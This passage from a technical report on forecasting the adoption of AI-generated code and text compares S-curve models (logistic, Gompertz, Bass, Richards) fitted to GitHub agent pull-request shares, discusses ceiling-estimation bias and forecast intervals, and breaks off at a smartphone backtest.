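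Marchetti and Nakicenovic saw another kind of early slowdown in energy markets. A new fuel at first relies on outside investment and spreads very fast. Once the new industry has to fund itself, the fuel spreads more slowly, usually by the time its share reaches 2% or 3%. Natural gas was an exception, sometimes keeping its early pace up to 10%. Where the slowdown hadn't appeared, they suspected it would come later and guessed the eventual slope from earlier substitutions in the same market. A slope measured entirely below a 3% share may therefore be too steep for both the doubling rule and the logistic rule.

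### Simpler rivals

Trend extrapolation depends on choosing a suitable curve, as Tsai and colleagues note, and technology forecasters have not settled on one best method. Any S-curve is therefore worth comparing with rules that take a minute to work out. The simplest rule assumes no change, which keeps GitHub's share at 40%. This is the right forecast for a share that has just reached its ceiling, though it seems implausible for one growing so fast.

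A straight-line forecast adds the same number of percentage points in each period. GitHub's share rose by 23 points in six months, so the forecast reaches 63% in March 2027 and 86% in September 2027. It passes 100% around the end of 2027, later than the doubling forecast does.

The mirror rule applies constant-factor growth to the other side. Instead of the AI share doubling at a steady pace, the remaining share halves at a steady pace:

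share after t periods = 1 − (1 − p0) × s^t

Here s is the fraction of the remainder left after each period. GitHub's remainder fell from 83% to 60%, so s is 0.72 and the remainder halves about every 13 months. This could happen if the same fraction of holdouts switched every month, however many others had already switched. Such a process involves no imitation, whereas in the logistic the new method gains fastest when both methods are common.

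| Rule | What repeats every six months | March 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No change | Nothing changes | 40% | 40% | 40% |
| Mirror rule | Remainder × 0.72 | 57% | 69% | 77% |
| Straight line | Share + 23 points | 63% | 86% | 109% |
| Logistic | Odds × 3.25 | 68.5% | 87.6% | 95.8% |
| Doubling | Share × 2.35 | 94% | 221% | 521% |

Every rule except "no change" reproduces both of GitHub's readings exactly (own calculations). An asymmetric S-curve, which slows earlier or later than the logistic, would give another set of forecasts.

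Extended back six months from March 2026, the doubling rule gives a share of 7.2% and the logistic gives 5.9%. The straight line gives −6% and the mirror rule gives −15%, which are impossible. The mirror rule never passes 100% but falls below zero, so it can describe only the later part of an adoption history, just as the doubling rule can describe only the early part.

Near 0%, the logistic multiplies the share by nearly k, and near 100% it divides the remainder by nearly k, as the mirror rule does. The mirror rule's forecast for GitHub is still much lower than the logistic's because it uses the rate from the middle of the curve, where the remainder was shrinking slowly. From September 2027 to March 2028, the remainder drops from 12.4% to 4.2% in the logistic forecast but only from 31% to 23% under the mirror rule.

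A reading for March 2027 would settle whether GitHub's share is still doubling, since the doubling forecast of 94% is far from every other forecast in the table. It might not distinguish the straight line from the logistic, because those two are less than 6 points apart that month and less than 2 points apart in September 2027. A modest change in how many agents GitHub detects could hide a gap of that size. The two forecasts differ clearly only in early 2028, when the straight line has passed 100% and the logistic has not.

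## The Gompertz, Bass and Bertalanffy–Richards curves

A logistic curve is symmetric, so it takes as long to climb from 10% to 50% as from 50% to 90%, but real adoption need not be symmetric. The Gompertz and Bass curves start to slow before the halfway point, and the Bertalanffy–Richards curve can start to slow before or after it. All three can fit the same early data as a logistic curve and still give a different forecast.

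### The Gompertz curve

Wagenvoort (2026), in *A brief exploration of S-curves*, an Oxford thesis on forecasting energy technologies, traces the curve to 1825, when Benjamin Gompertz used it to describe human mortality. Researchers later fitted it to tumours, bacteria and the spread of new products. Its equation is

share = L × e^(−e^(−k(t − t0)))

L is the ceiling, k sets the speed and t0 is the date of the inflection point. At that date the share is L/e, or 36.8% of the ceiling. With a ceiling of 100%, taking logarithms gives

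ln(share) = −e^(−k(t − t0))

On a Gompertz curve with a ceiling of 100%, the logarithm of the share is negative and shrinks towards zero by a constant factor per period. GitHub's share was 17% in March 2026 and 40% in September, with logarithms of −1.772 and −0.916, so the six-month factor is 0.517. Multiplying −0.916 by 0.517 gives −0.474, so the forecast for March 2027 is e^(−0.474), or 62%.

| Month | Logarithm of the share | Gompertz forecast | Logistic forecast |
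|---|---|---|---|
| March 2026 (measured) | −1.772 | 17% | 17% |
| September 2026 (measured) | −0.916 | 40% | 40% |
| March 2027 | −0.474 | 62% | 68.5% |
| September 2027 | −0.245 | 78% | 87.6% |
| March 2028 | −0.127 | 88% | 95.8% |

These forecasts are this report's own calculations. On the Gompertz curve, the share passed its inflection point in August 2026, so growth is already slowing, whereas on the logistic curve growth speeds up until November. The two forecasts are only 6 points apart in March 2027. A year later, people would still start 12% of pull requests under the Gompertz forecast, three times the 4% under the logistic. The Gompertz curve takes about 28 months to go from 10% to 90%, compared with 22 for the logistic, and doesn't reach 99% until early 2030.

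Growth slows on a Gompertz curve because the share's percentage growth rate, k times −ln(share), falls by the same proportion every month from the start. For GitHub it is about 19% a month at a share of 17%, 10% at 40% and 1% at 90%. The odds keep rising, but by less in each six-month period. They rise 3.25-fold in the six months to September 2026, then 2.5-fold, 2.2-fold and 2.1-fold. If a plot of log-odds against time bends downwards, a forecaster has some reason to try a Gompertz curve, although mixed groups or a ceiling below 100% would also bend it.

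*The dynamics of innovation diffusion* recommends the Gompertz curve for technologies that spread quickly at first and then meet resistance, which describes the curve's shape but doesn't explain it. Wagenvoort's main objection is that many technologies begin with roughly steady exponential growth, whereas a Gompertz curve's growth rate is higher the further back one goes. Extended backwards, the Gompertz curve for GitHub gives a share of 3.2% in September 2025 and 0.13% in March 2025, a rise of about 25 times in six months. The logistic gives 5.9% and 1.9%. An older GitHub reading would help to choose between them, as long as GitHub detected agents as reliably then as it does now.

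The logistic curve gives the same forecast whether it is fitted to the agents' share or to everyone else's, but the Gompertz curve doesn't. A Gompertz curve fitted to the share that agents did not start, which fell from 83% to 60%, forecasts that the agents' share will be 75% in March 2027 and 98% in September 2027. The forecaster has to decide which side of the substitution slows early, and two data points aren't enough to determine that.

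### The Bass model

Frank Bass's 1969 model gives people two reasons to buy a product. Some buy on their own, perhaps after seeing an advertisement, and others buy because people around them already have. If F is the fraction of eventual buyers who have bought so far, then

dF/dt = (p + qF)(1 − F)

The last factor, 1 − F, is the fraction who haven't bought yet, and p + qF is the rate at which they do. The coefficient of innovation, p, doesn't depend on how many others own the product. The coefficient of imitation, q, is multiplied by F, so its effect grows as more people buy. The ceiling, m, is the total number of eventual buyers.

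Suppose a product will eventually reach 1,000 households, with p = 0.03 and q = 0.38 a year, which are typical values for consumer goods. In the first year there is nobody to imitate, so 3% of the households buy (30 households). In the second year, 3% of the remaining 970 buy on their own (29 households) and 0.38 × 0.03 = 1.14% buy by imitation (11 households).

| Year | Chance that a household without one buys | Buy on their own | Buy by imitation | Own one at year's end |
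|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3.0% | 30 | 0 | 30 |
| 2 | 4.1% | 29 | 11 | 70 |
| 4 | 7.7% | 26 | 41 | 190 |
| 6 | 13.4% | 22 | 75 | 370 |
| 8 | 21.1% | 16 | 95 | 588 |

Sales peak in year 8, when 110 households buy. After that, each remaining household is still more likely to buy than it was the year before, but too few remain for total sales to keep rising. The inflection point is at F = 1/2 − p/(2q), which is 46% here. Since p can't be negative, the inflection point of a Bass curve is never above 50%.

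If p is zero, the equation becomes dF/dt = qF(1 − F), which is the logistic, and someone must already own the product for others to imitate. If q is zero, the same fraction of holdouts buys every year, which is the mirror rule from the previous section. With a ceiling of 100%, the Bass curves through GitHub's two readings therefore give between 57% and 68.5% for March 2027, depending on the ratio of p to q. The ratio in the household example gives 65% (own calculations).

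The Bass model suits first purchases of refrigerators better than pull requests, since a programmer chooses again with every change and can go back to working by hand. Some versions of the model in *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* add a term for people who stop using the product. Albert Bemmaor showed in 1994 that buyers who differ in how inclined they are to buy can produce the same curve, so the curve doesn't prove that people imitated each other.

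The model's best-known weakness appears when forecasters fit it before sales have peaked. Bass's original method treats next year's sales as a formula in S, the number of owners so far:

next year's sales = pm + (q − p)S − (q/m)S²

The last term eventually stops growth, but it is small early on. In the third year of the example, it reduces sales from about 55 households to 53. The estimate of the market size, m, depends largely on this term, and errors in the sales data can easily exceed 2 households.

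Early sales can be almost the same even when one market is twice the size of the other. With 2,000 eventual buyers, p = 0.015 and q = 0.365, sales in the first four years are 30, 40, 54 and 71 households, or 195 in total. With the original 1,000 buyers they are 30, 40, 53 and 67, or 190 in total. By year 8 the totals are clearly different, at 708 and 588, but by then annual sales in the smaller market have reached their peak (own calculations).

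The survey reports that Bass's method tends to underestimate q, and that most researchers moved to fitting the curve directly. In 2004, Venkatesan and colleagues found that combining such a fit with a genetic algorithm, which improves a population of candidate answers by trial and selection, gave unbiased estimates from pre-peak data. A better search helps if the usual method gets stuck on a poor answer, but it can't do much to distinguish two markets that look nearly the same for four years. Bayesian methods add information by starting from the values of p and q for similar products, but that only works if the products really are similar.

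### The Bertalanffy–Richards curve

Biologists developed this curve to describe how fish and other animals grow. Wagenvoort writes it as

share = L / (1 + e^(−βk(t − t0)))^(1/β)

L is again the ceiling. The parameter k is the growth rate at the very start, when the share is close to zero, and t0 moves the whole curve earlier or later. The new parameter, β, sets how soon the ceiling begins to slow growth, as the percentage growth rate shows:

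growth rate = k × (1 − (share/L)^β)

When the share reaches 20% of its ceiling, a Richards curve has lost 20% of its initial proportional growth rate if β = 1, 34% if β = 2/3, and 4% if β = 2. Its inflection point is at (1 + β)^(−1/β) of the ceiling. The curve is the logistic when β = 1, and it approaches the Gompertz curve as β approaches zero with βk held fixed.

The calculation takes little more work than for the logistic. For a ceiling of 100%, the share raised to the power −β, minus 1, shrinks by a constant factor each period. With β = 2/3, GitHub's readings give 2.26 and then 0.842, so the factor is 0.373. The next value is 0.314, which corresponds to a share of 1.314 to the power −1.5, or 66%.

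| β | Inflection point | March 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Near 0 (Gompertz) | 36.8% | 62% | 78% | 88% |
| 2/3 | 46.5% | 66% | 85% | 94% |
| 1 (logistic) | 50% | 68.5% | 87.6% | 95.8% |
| 2 | 57.7% | 74% | 94% | 99% |

All four curves pass exactly through both GitHub readings (own calculations), but their values of k can't be compared directly. For GitHub, k is 0.11 a month on the Gompertz curve, 0.25 with β = 2/3 and 0.20 on the logistic. A forecaster who takes a growth rate from an older technology therefore has to use the curve it was fitted with.

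Real diffusion curves have no strong overall tendency to skew in either direction. In the studies that Wagenvoort reviews, the logistic did better for mobile phones and tractors in the United States, the Gompertz for cars in the Netherlands and telecommunications in Thailand, and the Bass model for online shopping in Australia. Meade and Islam compared 22 kinds of S-curve and concluded that getting the symmetry right matters more than the exact formula.

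Wagenvoort's abstract calls diffusion "systematically asymmetric" and recommends β = 2/3, which puts the fastest growth slightly before the halfway point. The detailed results are weaker than the abstract suggests. Among 120 mature technologies, just over half had a fitted β above 1, which puts their fastest growth after the halfway point. Wagenvoort describes 2/3 as a "pragmatic compromise" between tests that favoured values from about 0.35 to 1.28.

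### Why adoption might slow early

The logistic curve assumes that everyone who hasn't switched has the same chance of switching, which depends only on how many others have switched. In practice, the last people to adopt often differ from the first. Everett Rogers, whose 1962 book popularised the study of diffusion, called the first 2.5% of adopters innovators and the last 16% laggards. If laggards need more persuading, the end of the curve takes longer than the beginning. The same can happen if people adopt only once enough of their contacts have. A product can then spread fast within closely connected groups and slow down when it reaches people with few connections. Wagenvoort cites work by Young in which such thresholds make adoption slow down before it reaches 50%.

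But differences between people can also speed up adoption. *The dynamics of innovation diffusion* describes work by Fibich and Golan that lets consumers differ in the Bass model. Adoption is generally slower than with identical consumers if they differ only in p or only in q, but it can be faster if they differ in both and those quick to buy on their own are not also the keenest imitators.

The work can also get harder. Railway builders use up the profitable routes first. Programmers probably hand agents the routine changes first, while changes that depend on unwritten knowledge of a system stay with people for longer. The early growth rate then reflects the easy part of the work. This matters less for code if agents improve faster than the remaining tasks get harder.

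Combining groups that grow at different rates bends the log-odds line, as the previous section showed, and can also make the total slow early. Suppose three equally large groups of companies all start with an AI share of 5%. The odds double every year in the slow group, quadruple in the middle one and grow eightfold in the fast one, so each group follows a logistic curve exactly. The last two columns of the table show a forecaster's predictions from the combined shares for years 1 and 2 (own calculations).

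| Year | Slow group | Middle group | Fast group | Combined | Logistic forecast | Gompertz forecast |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 17% | 30% | 19% | | |
| 2 | 17% | 46% | 77% | 47% | | |
| 3 | 30% | 77% | 96% | 68% | 77% | 71% |
| 4 | 46% | 93% | 99.5% | 79% | 93% | 85% |
| 5 | 63% | 98% | 99.9% | 87% | 98% | 93% |

The fast group produces most of the early growth and then levels off, so further growth depends more and more on the slow group. The Gompertz forecast is much closer than the logistic, although neither group follows a Gompertz curve, but it is also too high by year 4.

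Wagenvoort found a similar effect in a simulation of 120 technologies that all followed a Bertalanffy–Richards curve with β = 2/3 but had different speeds and starting dates. Their pooled growth rates seemed to decay as they would on a Gompertz curve. A good Gompertz fit to a total may therefore be weak evidence of how any one group adopts. Where separate figures exist, for example by company size or programming language, forecasting each group and adding up the results is safer.

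Adoption can also speed up late, which would call for a β above 1. If software tools and company procedures come to assume that an agent writes the first draft, working by hand becomes less convenient, and holdouts may switch sooner than a logistic curve would predict. A company can also order everyone to switch.

### What an extra parameter costs

Short series rarely contain enough information to estimate β reliably. The Bertalanffy–Richards curve has four parameters, one more than the three of a logistic with an unknown ceiling, so fitting it to five observations leaves only one degree of freedom for checking whether the curve is wrong. The extra parameter almost always improves the fit to past data, partly because it lets the curve follow errors in those data.

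Suppose a share follows a logistic curve through 10%, 25%, 50%, 75% and 90%, and a forecaster who knows the ceiling is 100% has only the first three readings. If the third is mismeasured as 52%, a Bertalanffy–Richards curve through the three readings has β = 1.34 and forecasts 79% and then 93%. If it is mismeasured as 48%, β is 0.69 and the forecasts are 71% and 86%. A logistic curve fitted to the same readings is off by only about 2 points in the first period and less than 2 in the second (own calculations). An error of 2 points in one reading is therefore enough to make a symmetric curve look asymmetric in either direction, and the Bertalanffy–Richards forecast errors are roughly double those of the logistic or worse.

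Longer series do not remove the problem. Wagenvoort generated artificial series with a true β of 2/3, matching the lengths and noise of the 120 real series, then estimated β from each. The median estimate was 0.72, close to the true value, but some absurdly large estimates raised the mean to 8.6. Even the shortest of these series had 11 observations, and all covered most of an S-curve. Estimates from five or six readings in the early part of a curve should be considerably worse.

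Marinakis (2012), in *Forecasting technology diffusion with the Richards model*, used fragments of data computed from the model to test how much of the curve a forecaster needs. Sparse data gave accurate parameters only if they reached well into the part where growth slows, while dense data could stop when growth was still speeding up. Real readings contain errors that computed ones don't, so they would presumably need to cover more of the curve. This is a problem for forecasting AI-written code, because most series have few readings and those come from the early or middle part of the curve.

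Wagenvoort fixed β at 2/3 for every technology and estimated only the ceiling, speed, date and noise level from each series. This makes the forecast slightly wrong for any technology whose curve is asymmetric to a different degree, but much less sensitive to a single bad data point. A forecaster with few observations can do the same, then repeat the calculation with two or three other values of β. With the values in the table above, people's share of GitHub pull requests in March 2028 ranges from 1% to 12%, without accounting for uncertainty about the ceiling.

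## How high the curve goes and how wide the forecast should be

The logistic forecast for GitHub assumes a ceiling of 100%, but a logistic curve with a ceiling of 60% also passes exactly through the two readings, 17% in March 2026 and 40% in September. To fit it, a forecaster replaces the odds p/(1 − p) with p/(L − p), where L is the ceiling. The readings become 0.17/0.43 = 0.395 and 0.40/0.20 = 2, a 5.06-fold rise in six months. Another 5.06-fold rise by March 2027 gives 10.1, which converts back to a share of 0.60 × 10.1/11.1, or 55%.

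| Ceiling | June 2026 | March 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 28.2% | 55% | 59% | 60% |
| 80% | 27.3% | 63% | 75% | 78% |
| 100% | 27.0% | 68.5% | 87.6% | 95.8% |

The three curves differ by barely a point in June 2026 but are 36 points apart by March 2028 (own calculations), so a third reading helps only if it is extremely accurate. If GitHub's June share had been 27%, the logistic curve through all three readings would have a ceiling of 99%. A June share of 28% would give a ceiling of 64%, and 29% would give 53%. At 26%, no ceiling would fit, because the share would have grown by a slightly larger factor in the second three months than in the first.

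A ceiling below 100% can be real, like the one Griliches found for hybrid corn in western Kansas, or it can come from the measurement, if a detector always misses some of AI's work. A forecaster can also set the ceiling above 100%, as in a forecast of automated AI research discussed later. The curve then reaches 100% on a definite date.

### Estimating the ceiling from early data

With a longer series, a forecaster can estimate the ceiling, usually by trying many ceilings, computing the log-odds relative to each, and keeping the one that puts the points closest to a straight line. Wagenvoort tested this method on artificial series with known ceilings. Each had 50 yearly readings from a logistic curve whose odds grew by about 35% a year, with random errors of around 10% in the early readings. The series stopped at various points between 1% and 95% of the ceiling, and Wagenvoort fitted 10,000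 series for each stopping point.

Curves fitted to series that stopped early gave ceilings much too low. When the last reading was at 5% of the true ceiling, the median estimate was about 40% of the true value, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 20% to 55%. So if a share is heading for 100%, a forecaster who fits a curve when it has reached 5% would typically expect it to stop at around 40%. The typical forecast matched the true curve until about 20% and then fell below it.

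Fitting the curve directly to the raw readings, another common method, gave a better median estimate, about 70% of the true ceiling. But the middle half of the estimates ranged from 20% of the true ceiling to 20 times it.

Early readings make it hard to estimate the ceiling and the inflection date separately. The log-odds relative to a ceiling L are ln(p) − ln(L − p). When p is far below L, the second term is almost constant, so changing the ceiling only shifts the whole line up or down, and an earlier or later inflection date can cancel the shift. If the log-odds grow by 0.3 a year, estimating the ceiling at 40% of its true value moves the inflection date earlier by ln(2.5)/0.3, or about three years. This matches the simulations, which put the inflection seven years after the last reading when it was ten years away.

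This explains why the estimates scatter, but not why most of them are too low. Wagenvoort's simulations show a tendency to underestimate the ceiling, but with 20 readings and five times as much noise, the method overestimated it.

In the main simulations, the underestimate lasted until the series had covered 30% to 40% of the curve. It ended earlier in some variants, at about 25% when each new reading lengthened the series and below 20% for Gompertz curves. Extra readings from the early part of the curve reduce the scatter but do little to reduce the bias. According to Wagenvoort, 50 readings that reach 20% of the ceiling provide a kind of information that 100 readings reaching 5% don't.

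Debecker and Modis (1994), in *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, ran about 35,000 simulated fits and published look-up tables for the uncertainty in the curve's ceiling, speed and date. Their rule of thumb requires data that cover at least half of the S-curve, with each reading accurate to better than 10%. GitHub's 40% covers less than half of the curve if the ceiling is 100%, but two-thirds of it if the ceiling is 60%. A forecaster therefore needs some idea of the ceiling to know whether the rule applies.

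### Correcting the estimate

Wagenvoort's correction is a bootstrap, which measures an estimator's error by applying the estimator to simulated copies of the data. It relies on the fact that early data give a fairly accurate growth rate and noise level even when they give a poor estimate of the ceiling.

The forecaster first fits the curve as usual, then simulates many series with the estimated growth rate and noise but a known ceiling. Fitting the simulated series shows how far the fitted ceiling falls below the true one at each stage of the curve. The forecaster judges which stage the real data have reached by comparing the time between the last reading and the estimated inflection date with the same interval in the simulations. The forecaster then divides the original ceiling estimate by the average ratio of fitted to true ceiling at that stage and refits the other parameters. If the first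 fit gave a ceiling of 30% and the simulated fits averaged 40% of their true ceilings, the corrected ceiling would be 75%.

In the main simulations this removed nearly all of the bias. For series that stopped at 5% of the curve, the median corrected ceiling was about right, though the middle half of the estimates still ran from 60% to 125% of the true value. With twice the noise, the median for series that stopped between 1% and 5% of the curve was still only 30% to 80% of the true ceiling. The method also can't correct a series whose errors have the same absolute size throughout, because it relies on errors that scale with the curve. For a share, the division can put the corrected ceiling above 100%, so the forecaster has to impose that limit separately.

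With the correction, electric cars were forecast to make up about 70% of new car sales worldwide by 2030, up from about 20% in 2024. The International Energy Agency's scenario for reaching net-zero emissions has 65%. Electric cars' share of all cars on the road was forecast to rise from about 5% in 2024 to over 25%, compared with 22% in the agency's scenario. The corrected forecast for solar capacity, which is a quantity rather than a share, was a rise from 1,852 gigawatts to 9,035, about a third more than the agency's 6,699.

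These forecasts are much less reliable than the simulations. The car series have only 15 readings each, with about four times the noise of the main simulations, and the solar series has 50 readings with five times the noise. Wagenvoort presents the forecasts as illustrations of the method and says the car data make the method's validity hard to judge. The sales forecast looks reasonable as an extrapolation. It requires the odds to grow by about 45% a year (own calculation), which is close to the recent pace, with the sales share doubling every two years.

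### Calling the bend too early

Setting the ceiling too low makes a fitted curve bend too early, and forecasters can make the same mistake without fitting a curve. In *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Scott Alexander accepts that the slogan "all exponentials eventually become sigmoids" (S-curves) is technically true, but objects to the assumption that the bend is due now. The United Nations repeatedly projected that falling birth rates would flatten, but they kept falling. Official forecasts of solar power repeatedly showed growth levelling off just after a record year.

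Alexander's main example is *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?* (Ge, Bastani and Bastani, 2026), which reanalyses data from METR, an organisation that tests AI models. METR measures a model's time horizon, the length of the tasks it completes half the time, based on how long they take humans. METR had found that the horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, and that an S-curve fitted to the same data would not bend until far in the future.

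Ge and colleagues fitted an S-curve to the 15 leading models in the data, from GPT-2 in 2019 to GPT-5.1 Codex Max in November 2025. They dated the inflection point to 6 June 2025, which had already passed. They calculated that the S-curve fitted far better than METR's exponential, with a mean squared error of 27 against 340.

Most of that difference may come from how each side measured error. METR minimised errors in the logarithm of the horizon, so missing by a factor of two counts equally for any model. Ge and colleagues minimised errors in the horizon itself, so forecasting double the true value adds 900 times as much to the error for a model with a two-hour horizon as for one with a four-minute horizon (own calculation). A few recent models therefore largely determine their curve. Ge and colleagues concede that the comparison isn't fair, and that they tested the S-curve only on the data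 used to fit it.

The paper proposed a second model, which multiplies two S-curves, one for the underlying language model and one for the reasoning training that developers added from late 2024. The paper put the inflection points at November 2024 and June 2026. The combined curve stays close to METR's forecast until about July 2026, then flattens unless there is a new breakthrough. The paper's stated aim was to show how fragile the exponential forecast was, not to offer a rigorous alternative.

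*On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reports that METR's plot, to which METR kept adding models until Claude Mythos in May 2026, still shows an exponential rise. The paper also questions how useful time horizons are as a measure of capability. The added models count against the single S-curve, in which growth slows from June 2025. They provide little evidence about the two-part model, because its forecast differs from METR's only after the plot ends.

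For a trend that nobody understands, Alexander instead uses Lindy's law, under which a process should last about as long again as it already has. In his version, a trend that has lasted t years has an s/(t + s) chance of ending within the next s years. He dates the era of rapid AI scaling from 2019, seven years before he wrote, which gives a 2/9 or 22% chance that it ends within two years and an even chance that it lasts at least seven more.

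This default suits a time horizon, which has no upper limit. METR introduced the measure partly because accuracy on a test can't exceed 100% and so can't show whether growth is exponential. A share can't exceed 100% either, so the doubling forecast for GitHub must fail by about April 2027, however long the share has already been growing at that pace.

Lindy's law can still apply to the log-odds, which have no limit. It then implies that the odds will keep growing at their recent pace for some time, and that the share's growth will slow only as much as a 100% ceiling requires. Assuming a 60% ceiling adds the claim that growth in the odds will soon fade out. That claim needs evidence from outside the curve, such as a rule that reserves some of the work for people. Without such evidence, the forecaster risks the mistake that Alexander describes. A fitted ceiling is poor evidence because early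 fits tend to put it too low, as Wagenvoort's simulations show.

### When AI's share of text seemed to level off

Some shares seem to stop rising early. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *The Widespread Adoption of Large Language Model-Assisted Writing Across Society*, estimated the share of text that language models had written or substantially changed in complaints to a U.S. consumer regulator, company press releases, job advertisements and United Nations press releases. In all four, the share rose quickly a few months after ChatGPT's release in November 2022, and growth slowed or stopped during 2023.

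| Text | Earlier reading | Later reading | Change in odds |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consumer complaints | 15.3% (August 2023) | 17.7% (August 2024) | × 1.19 |
| Company press releases on Newswire | 24.3% (December 2023) | 23.8% (September 2024) | × 0.97 |
| UN press releases | 10.1% (third quarter of 2023) | 13.7% (third quarter of 2024) | × 1.41 |

The AI share of text stopped rising only in company press releases. In UN releases, its odds still rose by about 40% in a year (own calculations). *The Rise of AI-Generated Content in Wikipedia* (2024) found a clearer rise in UN releases with a different detector, the commercial tool GPTZero, which flagged 12.5% of those published in 2023 and up to 20% of those published in 2024. It counted releases, whereas Liang and colleagues estimated a share of text, so the levels aren't comparable, but the trends should be.

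Liang and colleagues suggest that the plateau may have occurred because willing users had already adopted the tools or because newer models' writing had become harder to detect. Harder detection could hide a lot of growth. If a detector caught all AI text in 2023 and three-quarters of it a year later, a true rise from 24% to 32% would look flat. The press-release series ends in September 2024, so it can't show whether the plateau lasted.

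AI's share of new web articles plateaued for longer. Graphite, a digital marketing agency, ran AI detectors on articles published since 2020. The Star's *AI-generated writing was taking over the Internet. But then something unexpected happened* (2026) reports that the share reached 36% in the first year after ChatGPT's release and 48% in the second, then stayed around 50% from January 2025 until the data ended in March 2026. A logistic forecast with a 100% ceiling, fitted to the 36% and 48% readings, would have given 60% for the third year, about 10 points too high (own calculation).

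The Star mentions that AI-generated articles do much worse than human-written ones in search, which is a possible reason for the plateau because publishers may gain little from producing more of them. Profitability limited the adoption of hybrid corn in the western plains in a similar way. But according to Axios' *AI hasn't overtaken human writers online* (2026), Graphite counts only articles that are primarily AI-generated, so the use of AI for editing could still be growing.

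Forecasts for online text have also been much too high. Axios' *AI writing hasn't overwhelmed the web yet* (2025) cites a 2022 report from Europol, the European police agency, which estimated that AI would generate 90% of online content by 2026. Even compared with Graphite's 50% for articles, the forecast odds were nine times too high (9:1 instead of 1:1), though online content is a broader category.

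The share of all web pages that contain AI-generated or AI-edited text was still rising in 2026. *The uneven rise of AI-generated web content* (Visokay, Pan and colleagues, 2026) sampled 5.1 million pages from regular snapshots of the public web and, after correcting for the errors of two detectors, estimated the share at 24% in August 2026. The share had risen by 8.1 percentage points a year since January 2025, up from 4.6 points a year in the two years before.

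This doesn't contradict Graphite's plateau, since Graphite measures new articles and Visokay and colleagues measure everything online, including pages written long before ChatGPT. If a fraction n of pages is new each year and a share f of the new pages is AI-written, the overall share s changes by about

n × (f − s)

If AI's share of new pages (f) is fixed at 50% and its share of all pages (s) has averaged about 17% since January 2025, a rise in s of 8.1 points a year requires about a quarter of pages to be new or rewritten each year, which seems plausible. By the same formula, s should rise more slowly from here, by about 6.5 points a year, because it is now closer to f. If s keeps rising by 8 points or more a year through 2027, then either more than a quarter of pages are new or rewritten each year, or AI's share of new pages is above 50% when all kinds of pages are counted.

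The share's growth accelerated in percentage points, as Visokay and colleagues say, but slowed in odds. Their rates imply a share of about 2% in February 2023 and 11% in January 2025, so the odds multiplied by roughly 2.5 a year before January 2025 and by roughly 1.8 a year afterwards (own calculations). The 2% is uncertain because detector errors matter most at low shares, but a forecaster who extended the earlier growth rate in odds would have expected a share of about 34% in August 2026.

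Different parts of the web may also have different ceilings. In August 2026, 27.5% of pages on the least-linked sites, mostly small businesses and personal pages, contained AI text, compared with 11.6% on the most central sites, such as Wikimedia and the Internet Archive. The two least-linked of the study's six tiers produced about four-fifths of the total increase. The central sites may be adopting AI text later, or they may level off at a lower share, and we can't tell which from the totals.

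### Building an interval on the log-odds

Since the growth rate may change, a forecast needs a range as well as a central value. GitHub's log-odds rose by 1.180 between March and September 2026, from −1.586 to −0.405. If they rise by between half and one and a half times as much over the next six months (0.590 to 1.770), they will reach between 0.185 and 1.365, which correspond to shares of 55% and 80%.

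| Odds growth compared with recent rate | March 2027 | September 2027 | March 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Half | 55% | 68% | 80% |
| Same | 68.5% | 87.6% | 95.8% |
| One and a half times | 80% | 96% | 99.3% |

Because the range is built on the log-odds, its upper end can't pass 100%. A range of plus or minus 15 percentage points would reach 103% in September 2027. The log-odds range also becomes more lopsided as the forecast nears 100%, as it should. In March 2027 it extends 14 points below the central forecast and 11 above, and in March 2028 it extends 16 points below and less than 4 above.

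The March 2028 forecast isn't more certain than the March 2027 one just because its range is narrower in percentage points (20 points against 25). On the log-odds scale, its range is three times as wide. The share of pull requests that people start could be anywhere from 20% to 0.7% in March 2028, a 28-fold difference (own calculations).

The range of half to one and a half times is a judgement, so its probability of containing the outcome is unknown. Its width is reasonable, because the odds for Google's AI-written code grew about twice as fast after October 2025 as in the year before, although a change of definition may explain part of the speed-up.

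A series with several readings allows a less arbitrary range. If a forecaster has n past monthly changes in the log-odds, and the changes have a standard deviation of d (their typical distance from the average), the typical error of a forecast h months ahead is about

d × √(h + h²/n)

The h inside the root covers ordinary ups and downs in the coming months, which partly cancel out. The h²/n covers the error in the estimated average growth rate, which repeats every month and so builds up. With six past changes, the two terms are equal six months ahead, but 24 months ahead the second is four times as large as the first. For GitHub, if the six monthly changes had a standard deviation of 0.07, about a third of their average, a 95% range for March 2027 would be 54% to 80% (own calculation, multiplying the typical error by 2.57 because there are only six changes). The formula treats the changes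 as independent, so its range is too narrow if fast months tend to follow fast months.

Sampling error is tiny by comparison, because GitHub counts pull requests on its whole platform, about 275 million in September. It would move the March 2027 forecast by only a few hundredths of a percentage point. Even rounding in the published figures matters more. GitHub gave September's share only as above 40%, and if it was 41%, the central forecast would rise from 68.5% to 70%.

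A survey has much more sampling error, but uncertainty about the growth rate still matters more. If the 17% and 40% had come from two surveys of 1,000 people each, and the odds grew at a constant rate, sampling error alone would give a 95% range of 62% to 75% for March 2027. That is about half as wide as the range from an uncertain growth rate. A larger survey would narrow only the range from sampling error.

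Differences in what counts as an agent's work can also be larger than sampling error. Amplifying's *Agent Trends*, which tracks pull requests in public GitHub projects, found that 32.5% of its sample carried an agent's mark in late September 2026, about 8 points below GitHub's own figure. With the same growth in odds, starting from 32.5% gives 61% for March 2027, while starting from 40% gives 68.5%. A forecast therefore has to state which series it predicts, or people may judge it against the wrong one.

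The range in the table assumes a ceiling of 100%. For March 2027, the forecast with a 60% ceiling and the half-speed forecast both give 55%, so a reading at that level wouldn't show whether growth had slowed or was about to stop. For September 2027, the forecast with a 60% ceiling gives 59%, below the table's range of 68% to 96%. A forecaster who thinks a 60% ceiling is possible should widen the range to include 59%. If growth might also run at half speed under that ceiling, the lower end for September 2027 falls to 55% (own calculations).

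## Tests on telephones, smartphones and 120 mature technologies

Smartphone ownership in the United States gives a backtest small enough to work through by hand. Pew Research Center's *Americans’ Use of Mobile Devices in 2026* (2026) reports that 35% of adults said they owned a smartphone in May 2011, when Pew first asked. The share was 56% in May 2013, 68% in July 2015 and 77% in November 2016. A backtest with May 2013 as the forecast origin uses the first two readings to predict the other two.

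### Smartphones from two readings

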